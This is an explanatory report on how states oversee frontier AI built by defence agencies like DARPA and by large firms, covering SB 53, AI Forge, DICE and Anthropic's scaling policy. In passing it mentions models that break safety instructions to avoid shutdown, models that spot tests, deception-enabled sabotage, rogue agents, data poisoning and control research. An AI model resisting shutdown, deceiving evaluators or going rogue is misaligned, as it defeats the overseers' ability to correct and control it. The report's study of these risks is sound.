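# State oversight of advanced AI built by defence research agencies and large firms

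## Advanced AI, who builds it and what oversight means

State oversight of advanced AI is the supervision, by public bodies, of the organisations that build the most capable AI systems. Two kinds of organisation build these systems. Defence research agencies, the best known of which is DARPA in the United States, fund and direct research for military use. A few large companies build general-purpose systems and sell access to them. Some researchers and officials believe that either kind of work could end in a catastrophe, and that the state must therefore supervise it. This argument is hard to judge until its main terms are defined more precisely, especially "oversight", because a government can fund a project, buy from it or own it without overseeing it.

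### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, program, solve mathematical problems and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job, such as playing chess. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. How close a model must be to the highest capability is debatable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) also defines the frontier by capability, and sets no fixed threshold of computing power because the frontier keeps moving.

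California's legislature instead chose a threshold based on computation. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including later fine-tuning. A company can calculate before training whether a model will cross this threshold, which it could hardly do if the threshold were based on capability. But a fixed number becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the largest models were already well past the threshold when the act became law that September. More ordinary models will cross it as computing gets cheaper.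 The act requires a state department to review the definition every year.

Developers train such a model instead of writing the rules it follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. The model starts as a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections each have a strength, or "weight". During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers show the model better examples and reward answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and code. Finally, they add other software, such as filters, web access and tools that let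 the model act as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human help. Training produces a file of weights, which anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can run.

Because developers did not write the rules a model follows, they have to test it to find out what it can do. In a pre-release evaluation, testers set the model dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software or giving advice on growing a pathogen, and try to talk it out of its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Developers mostly run the tests themselves. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on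 AI* (2026), the companies under evaluation largely design the methods, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses internally and has not released.

Few organisations can afford any of this. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which may be too low depending on what one counts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Spending has since risen steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts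 Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

If exploration is the expensive part, though, a company that learns from the leaders what works might follow them for much less. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over a year. MiniMax put a larger share of its money into final training runs, as expected of a firm that skips exploration. Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, the group of developers at the front is small, and the group just behind it may be a good deal larger. Anyone planning to supervise "the frontier" has to decide which group they mean.

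### The two kinds of developer

A defence research agency usually builds little itself. Its staff choose a military problem, pay universities and companies to work on it, and drop the lines of work that fail. The result is more often a new technique or a specialised system, such as software that flies an aircraft, than a general-purpose model. The project falls under a chain of command, and much of it may be secret. Much of the writing on AI risk also leaves out such projects. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that military uses bring serious dangers but excludes them from its study. California's act excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

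Companies build nearly all the frontier models. The United Nations panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that institutions in the United States produced 59 of the notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five of the largest: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Managers and boards decide what data to train on, which safeguards to add and when a model is safe enough to release, though elsewhere such decisions might fall to a public authority.

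### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or worse. The law can set a much lower threshold. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, which a bad industrial accident can also do. The World Internet Conference uses the term in a sense closer to the ordinary one, for consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Evidence for a billion-dollar cyberattack is far easier to find than evidence for a threat to the species, and people can switch from one meaning to the other in an argument without anybody noticing.

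People who worry about such a catastrophe usually have one of three routes in mind. One is misuse, where someone uses a model to do harm they could not otherwise do. Biological weapons are the standard example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is unclear how much the need for materials and equipment still holds novices back.

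Loss of control differs in that it can happen without anyone intending harm. AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The United Nations panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such laboratory behaviour is far from a catastrophe, and the World Internet Conference concedes that the conditions that could trigger one remain poorly understood.

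Conflict between states is the remaining route. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may skimp on testing, give software too much control over weapons, or strike first. The United Nations panel warns of a "race to the bottom" between countries as well as between corporations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the biggest danger is that the American and Chinese governments will each take the other's growing control over its labs for preparation for war. This complicates the case for state oversight, because the state is itself a source of the danger. SB 53 covers misuse and loss of control but not conflict between countries, which a single American state could hardly have legislated on.

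### The four conditions of oversight

Oversight is supervision by a body that is independent of the project, can inspect its internal work, can make it change course, and is accountable to someone for how it supervises. Supervision that fails any of these four conditions is not oversight, though it may still be useful.

An oversight body is independent if it loses nothing by finding against the project. The usual problem is money, since an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, rules that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the labs and the firms that inspect them. They have private auditors in mind, but a public body can have the same problem without any payment, because a ministry that badly wants a weapon is a poor judge of whether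 it is safe.

The same paper argues that auditors need more access than published material gives them. Much of what matters is legitimately confidential, and outsiders who read a company's test results often cannot tell what the test conditions were or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Auditors need to examine the inside of the model, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power and the records of its decisions, and they need to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues grade the assurance that audits give on four levels. The best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the technical means to do so do not yet exist.

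A supervisor has the power to change what is done if it can refuse a release, demand a repair or halt the work, and if the developer faces consequences for ignoring it. Persuasion alone falls short of this. It can work well for years and then fail when a lot of money or a military advantage is at stake.

People tend to forget accountability, perhaps because it concerns the supervisor and not the lab. A supervisor that meets the other three conditions can still be lazy, serve the firms it watches, or use its power to punish a company the government dislikes. Some other body, such as a court, a legislature or an inspector general, must be able to hold it to account. For private auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Secrecy makes accountability harder. According to AGORA's copy, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's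 Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but exempts those summaries from the public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly account of serious incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, which leaves the public little to judge the office by.

Some other arrangements are often treated as oversight. Customer's control is the influence that a buyer has through contract terms and the threat to buy elsewhere. It can be strong, but buyers can use it to remove safeguards as well as to strengthen them. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits on military use of its models. A firm's own safety rules lack independence because the firm can rewrite them. Twelve companies published or updated such rules in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the United Nations panel notes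 that developers set the danger thresholds themselves, with no outside verification. SB 53 moves partway towards oversight by requiring large developers to publish and follow their rules or face a civil penalty, but the developers still decide most of what the rules contain.

Ownership is the easiest of the three to confuse with oversight, because it gives the state so much access and power. But a state that owns a lab wants it to succeed and will find its failures embarrassing, so it lacks the independence that oversight requires. To oversee its own lab, the state needs a separate body outside the ministry in charge.

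### Degrees of state involvement

Between leaving a developer alone and owning it, a state has several options. In order of how much of the decision passes from the developer to the state, they are:

1. Disclosure. The developer must tell the state, and often the public, what it is building and how it handles the risks. SB 53 belongs here; an analysis for the California Assembly describes its approach as "very light-touch".
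2. Testing. Government experts examine the model themselves, ideally before its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, does this by voluntary agreement with companies.
3. Licensing. The developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and has to show that the model is safe enough, much as a drug company does with a new medicine. The American executive order of June 2026 rejects this for frontier models and offers companies a voluntary route for giving the government early access.
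4. Power to stop a project. The state can halt training or have a model withdrawn, whether or not the developer needed a licence to begin.
5. Direction of work. The state decides what the developer builds, for whom and in what order.
6. Ownership. The state takes over the company or its assets, which is nationalisation.

Licensing and the power to stop a project could arguably swap places on the scale. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must wait until the regulator is satisfied, while a power to stop puts it on the state, which must notice the danger and act in time. In practice, a regulator that grants licences can usually revoke them too. An essay in the Cairo Review uses a coarser scale, from visibility through conditional permission to "operational integration", with seizure of the company as the extreme case. The essay predicts that the United States will move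 along that scale in stages, a process some call soft nationalisation.

A state can become more involved in an AI project without overseeing it better. Disclosure and testing let the state see what the project is doing, and licensing and the power to stop the project let it act on what it sees. Once the state directs the work, it is itself a developer, and someone else has to supervise it. This is the case from the start when a defence research agency builds the AI. A government that only tests a company's model may therefore oversee that company better than it oversees a military project it directs in detail.

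### Three invented cases

Suppose a defence ministry pays a university to build a system for planning naval operations, and an official reads a progress report every three months. The official can cut off the money, and parliament can ask how the ministry spent it. But the official sees only what the researchers chose to write down, and probably also picked the project and would be reluctant to admit that it went wrong. This arrangement provides power and accountability, but little access and no independence. An inspector from outside the ministry with the right to enter the laboratory and run tests would supply both.

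A bank that buys enough from a frontier lab can dictate terms, such as requiring that the model never move customers' money without a human check. This may well prevent some harm, but the bank has power only over the product it buys and cannot see what the lab is training next. It also answers to its own shareholders, who would like the model to be cheap and capable. A defence ministry in the bank's place would have a bigger contract, but its power would still be that of a customer.

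The hardest case is a public institute that examines every frontier model before release but cannot block any of them. It takes no money from the labs, sees whatever it asks to see, reports to parliament and may publish what it finds. A damning report can sometimes frighten off customers, investors and insurers, but then the pressure on the lab comes from them rather than the institute, and a lab that fears a rival's release more than bad publicity can go ahead anyway. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on outside audits of algorithms, warns against treating "audits" as a "magic incantation" and argues that outside auditors need institutions built to make their work effective. This institute lacks a regulator or a court with a duty to act on its findings. The power to forbid a release can belong to a separate body, provided that the findings reach it in time and both bodies answer for what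 they do.

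## Defence research agencies as developers of AI

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for military technology too uncertain for most other funders. The American government created it after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Its stated mission is still to "create and prevent technological surprise". It paid for early work on the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS receivers. It has funded AI since the 1960s, but its current AI work has little in common with a frontier lab's.

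### How DARPA works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It relies on programme managers, specialists who come from universities, companies or the armed forces and usually leave after three to five years. A manager designs a programme with a fixed end date, chooses outside teams (called "performers") to do the research, and can drop a team that falls short. DARPA also offers prizes of up to $10 million and pays for small trial projects to see whether a doubtful idea deserves a full programme. When a programme ends, the work usually stops unless an armed service or a company takes it over.

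Stephen Winchell, the agency's director, explained at a conference in May 2026 how it chooses what to fund. As Zoldi reports in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*, a proposer must explain without jargon what they want to do, how people do it today, what insight makes the new approach better, and which measurements would prove the idea right or wrong. The agency's leaders then ask whether the project is risky enough, where risk means the chance that the technology will fail. None of the four questions covers the harm a technology could do if it works.

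Rapid turnover of managers keeps the agency from protecting old projects out of habit, but the manager who made a project's important choices has often left by the time anyone uses the result.

DARPA can also make agreements outside most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the long rulebook on pricing, accounting and intellectual property that American agencies normally follow when they buy. Congress allows the Pentagon to make these agreements, called "other transactions". The two sides negotiate their own terms, including who owns the resulting inventions, so a start-up that could not cope with an ordinary defence contract can take part. Separate sections of the law cover research and prototypes, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office-wide Announcement* (2025), a standing call for ideas, relies on these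 powers. They let the agency move quickly, but fewer standard rules bind the performer, and more depends on what the manager puts in the agreement.

### Two earlier commitments to AI

In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on faster computers, AI software and military demonstrations. The demonstrations were a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The planners expected better chips to allow better AI software, and that software to allow the military systems, roughly on schedule. Much of the software consisted of rules experts had written by hand, and it failed in situations the experts had not foreseen. Later managers moved money from AI to high-performance computing. The initiative advanced parallel computing and speech recognition, but it did not produce the intelligent machines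 its planners had promised.

The agency made its next large commitment in 2018, when it promised $2 billion for AI over five years. According to Zoldi, Winchell counts 130 programmes from this effort and credits them with laying the groundwork for the AI now changing business and defence. That seems generous, because Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and companies then paid to train ever larger versions of it. DARPA has a better claim to credit for its work in earlier decades, when it supported university AI research that few companies wanted to fund.

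### Money, and what DARPA leaves to companies

Winchell says that DARPA is not trying to compete with the companies that build frontier models. Zoldi says the agency does work that commercial AI companies cannot or will not do. It looks for thousandfold gains in speed and very large cuts in power consumption. It also applies formal methods (mathematical proofs about how software will behave) to AI models, and brings companies and universities together to work on military problems.

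DARPA's budget limits the AI it can develop. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's official list of research spending, DARPA received $4.41 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. For 2026 Congress voted $4.32 billion, and a separate law added $467 million. The administration has asked for $5.04 billion for 2027, about 1.5% of the Pentagon's total request for research, development and testing. Congress had not passed the defence appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in 2026. DARPA's whole 2027 request is about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The request also has to cover DARPA's work on biology, spacecraft and microchips.

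It is hard to say how much of DARPA's money goes to AI, because no budget line is specifically for AI and some of the money is secret. The lines have names such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness". Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) puts one line of the 2026 request at $974 million. According to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, a guide to the defence budget, that line pays for classified programmes that the public budget books do not describe.

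### AI Forge

Of DARPA's programmes, AI Forge brings the agency closest to the frontier labs. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and the Commerce Department's CAISI. The White House had called for such a programme in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for university teams, military users need AI that keeps working under attack and whose decisions an operator can check, but companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, said in a talk that "the market will not solve this organically."

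Eight frontier AI companies helped to choose the research problems. In January 2026 they met with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and together they agreed on what became a list of fifteen problems. The companies also sit on a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for using their models, according to *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). Universities have the researchers but could not afford to work at that scale on their own.

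The fifteen problems fall into three areas:

- Interpretability is the study of why a model does what it does. Researchers would like to identify the processes inside a model that cause a decision, so that they can predict how it will behave under stress. They also want to trace failures that appear only after a long series of steps.
- AI control means keeping a system within its operator's intentions. One project might build a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may be untrustworthy. Another might find ways to correct or pause an agent while it is working.
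- Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attack. An enemy who slips a few altered files into the training data, for example, may be able to plant a flaw that shows itself only in particular circumstances.

Much of this would help civilian users too. For example, the guide acknowledges the evaluation gap and asks for tests that better predict behaviour in the field. But the programme also accepts some risks in advance. Some systems keep learning from new data during a mission, and an enemy could gradually corrupt them. The guide nevertheless "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and it offers no evidence for this. The researchers' task is to make such systems safer, and it does not include considering whether the military should have them at all.

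Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, administers the programme. In each round, a university may submit one five-page proposal on one of the problems. A governing council invites the best teams to present their ideas, and the winners get twelve months to carry them out. New rounds should follow about every six months. In a letter to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge described projects worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's site, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for the first round, so one project on each problem would cost at most $22.5 million, excluding computing. The site lists 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results yet. Teams should release their work under open licences, so any lab or regulator could use it.

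In return, DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, offers the companies greater credibility in national security and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. They will therefore influence how others check their products. This is reasonable for research, since outsiders can hardly study frontier models without the companies' help, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if the same group decided whether a model was safe to use.

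### The AI-flown F-16

DARPA has a longer history of building AI for a single military job. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, an AI agent flew the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind test jet, in a mock dogfight. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was now flying an F-16 from the standard fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Several contractors had designed a kit that connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software.

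A human pilot stays in the cockpit to watch the agent and can take control by flipping a switch, but does not approve each manoeuvre. This arrangement is known as "human on the loop". The announcement reports progress in testing, because the Air Force can now convert ordinary fighters and try out new agents in them much faster than with a single experimental aircraft. It gives no measure of how well the agent flew.

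The converted jets will next fly in a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which will test several agents and later several aircraft at once. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine, and combat beyond that range as the next step. Combat at longer range is harder because the agent must work from incomplete sensor data and guess what a distant enemy intends. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in such conditions. He was due to leave DARPA that month, and his deputy, from the Air Force's research laboratory, stayed on to provide continuity.

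The safety of these tests depends heavily on the pilot and the switch. DARPA hopes that the work will eventually let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which have nobody on board to take over. If these aircraft carry weapons, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons will apply.

### DICE

In June 2026 DARPA published *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a call for proposals for its programme of the same name on very large groups of AI agents. Such a group usually has a central planner, often an AI model itself, that hands out tasks and collects the answers. The planner becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and an enemy who disables or deceives it can defeat the whole group. DARPA is seeking groups that organise themselves instead.

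One method it suggests is an auction. A commander gives a mission to the agents within reach, which bid for any part of it that they can do and forward the rest to their neighbours. If an agent fails, the others hold a new auction for its task without changing the rest of the plan.

The programme will last 36 months, and its targets rise steeply:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
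| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages between agents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Growth of messages when *n* agents plan or adapt | *n*² | *n* log *n* | *n* |
| Steps for which an agent must keep to its role | no fixed number, no attack | 1,000, under attack | 10,000, under attack |

Whether such a group can work depends largely on how fast the number of messages grows as agents are added. If messages grow with the square of the number of agents, doubling the group quadruples the traffic, and at 100,000 agents the network would be overloaded. In the last phase, doubling the group should only double the traffic.

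Each agent must also stick to its task over thousands of steps, which current models do badly. Researchers with access to a model's internals can compare its internal activity with and without an assigned role. The difference shows them which way to push the activity if the agent drifts. With closed models, such as those most frontier labs sell, they would have to adjust the agent's memory, permitted tools and incentives for good behaviour instead. Either way, the performers build an adaptor for models made elsewhere. They do not have to train a frontier model to build a system with capabilities that no single model has.

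DARPA takes the danger of losing control seriously in its call. It tells performers to prepare for agents "going rogue" and pursuing their own goals, and the group must be able to detect and isolate such agents. A team that tests the system may not also help to build it, which gives the testers some independence, though they and the builders work for the same programme. All the demonstrations will take place in simulation. But having no centre makes the group hard for an enemy to stop, and may make it hard for its own commander to stop too. DARPA requires the group to remain under human control but leaves performers to work out how. Proposals were due in August 2026, so it is too early for results.

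### Other state efforts

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is a much larger programme in the US Energy Department. The department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and a few of them design nuclear weapons. The mission is meant to combine their computers and scientific data with AI to speed up research. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) reports $2.4 billion for the mission's consortium, and *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports $159 million in second-phase project awards. Companies receive money from the mission, but *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that they also provide computing and other resources in the hope of later revenue, and that Google has promised $40 million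 in AI use and cloud credits. The laboratories can train models for particular sciences but rely on the companies for frontier models.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) borrows DARPA's model of powerful programme managers, but it is a civilian body under the science ministry. It began work in 2023 with £800 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme, with planned funding of £59 million, set out to find mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within agreed limits in a particular setting, such as an electricity grid. Another programme seeks to make AI hardware radically cheaper. Both address problems that interest frontier labs, but ARIA does not train frontier models, and its budget would cover little of the cost of doing so.

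State-backed laboratories in China come closer to the frontier. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, then one of the largest models in the world. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trains general-purpose models and publishes their weights, and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has worked with Huawei on large language models. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have since taken the lead. The Shanghai laboratory built Intern-S1, a model for scientific work released in 2025, on a language model from Alibaba. A state-backed laboratory might sometimes count as a frontier developer if "frontier" includes models up to a year behind the best. China depends on companies for its most advanced models, as the United States does. The Chinese military's own projects are mostly secret.

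### How far the state is a developer

Of these bodies, only the Chinese laboratories can plausibly claim to train frontier models, and only under a generous definition. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at a hearing in May 2026 that private companies, not government-funded laboratories, lead this wave of technology (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). She had recently attended a classified briefing on the AI race with China, but her remark does not rule out a secret American project, because she could not have revealed one in public.

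The cost makes such a project unlikely for now, and the Pentagon has only just asked for a large stock of its own AI chips. Defence Blog, a military news site, reports a request of $4.2 billion for 2027, all of which depends on separate legislation in Congress. The budget line had no money in the two previous years. The hardware would let the Pentagon run AI on secret data without commercial cloud companies. It could also train models on the hardware, but $4.2 billion is less than half of Anthropic's bill for a single quarter. Meanwhile, the Pentagon buys from the labs. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reports agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

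The agencies do more than fund AI research. DARPA sets the aims of its programmes and pays performers to build new systems, such as the F-16 agent. In DICE, it may turn ordinary commercial models into something much harder to control. Neither project needs a training run close to the 10^26 operations at which California's law begins to apply, so a supervisor who looked only for large training runs would miss both. The supervisor would have to ask instead what the agency connects its models to and how much it lets them do without a person involved.

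DARPA's place in the Pentagon makes such questions more pressing. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told the same Senate hearing that DARPA is now under his leadership, as are the offices that bring commercial technology and AI into the armed forces. He described his task as delivering technology to the battlefield "at velocity and scale", and said his office also has a legal duty to provide "rigorous oversight" of military research. An official with both duties can examine and redirect DARPA's projects, but is not independent of them.

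## Large firms as developers of AI

The companies that build frontier models have far more money than any defence research agency. They also decide, under rules they write themselves, when a model is safe to use or sell.

### Money and computing power

Four companies pay for a large part of the world's AI data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending they forecast for 2026, which covers buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. DARPA's budget for the 2026 fiscal year, including the money from the separate law, is tiny compared with that total.

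| | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| The four companies together | $720–740 billion |
| DARPA, all programmes | $4.8 billion |

The companies are spending about 150 times as much as DARPA. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The comparison with DARPA somewhat exaggerates the gap, because some of the companies' money goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, while DARPA pays for research and rarely for buildings. But even if only half of the companies' spending went to AI, that half would be more than seventy times what DARPA spends.

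Much of the money goes into very large data centres. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, each need about a gigawatt of power at full size, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate misses some owners, but the total private share must be higher, because many other companies also own chips.

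According to Epoch AI, most of this computing power probably does not go to the top frontier labs, though their share could become much larger within a few years. Google, for example, divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. A supervisor who knew where all the chips were would still have to find out how their owners and renters were using them.

Labs that rent computing power have to commit to paying for it years ahead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of such spending. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic expects to grow, but a company with commitments this large has a strong reason to keep releasing models.

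### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can estimate a lab's spending and computing power fairly well, but not what its unreleased models can do. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic discussed Claude Mythos 5 alongside a model it called only "Model 2". Under its policy, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. Because Anthropic makes that determination, the public cannot know when the 30 days should begin.

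Firms can also keep important decisions about these models private for a while. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents and told the public afterwards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in an essay. Both decisions were cautious, and a lab that decided to carry on in similar circumstances would have had less reason to tell anyone.

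Labs usually describe their training data only in broad terms and treat their training methods as trade secrets. They publish more about their tests, though not always the evidence itself. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on private evidence, including the company's own test suites, internal monitoring and a survey about how its models were used inside the company. Readers of the risk report were given summaries of the results.

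Outsiders may find it hardest to judge how much of a lab's research AI now does. If AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026, with access that few outsiders get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

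Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable commercially, and arguably on safety grounds too. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts, but the public has to take much of the rest on trust.

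The lab also sets the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review's publication, but it cut nothing. According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has since begun to work with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have access much like an employee's. This should considerably narrow the gap between employees and the few outsiders involved, although Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

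### How a safety framework works

A company safety framework is a published set of rules for handling models that could be very dangerous. The company lists dangerous capabilities in advance, tests its models for them, adds safeguards when a model comes close to having one, and decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with their own.

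The dangerous capabilities are called capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind.
- A model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
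- AI systems have enough access and enough capacity for deception that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. For now Anthropic tests this only for research on AI itself.

Anthropic can meet the research threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for much of the change and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

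Doubling the speed of progress is harder than it sounds, because progress compounds. If a lab triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in an ordinary year, the combined effect is like having 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the speed means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling every researcher's output might not be enough to do this.

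Staff then collect evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold by running tests, sometimes with outside help, and observing how the model behaves. Anthropic does not specify in advance which results would decide the question, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly. This lets staff use better tests as they appear, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its rules. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must describe the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

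The safeguards depend on the threshold. To prevent its models from being used to make weapons, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests and answers, vets the users it exempts, pays outsiders to find ways round the filters, and protects the model's weights from theft. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems.

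Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Going ahead requires approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already create.

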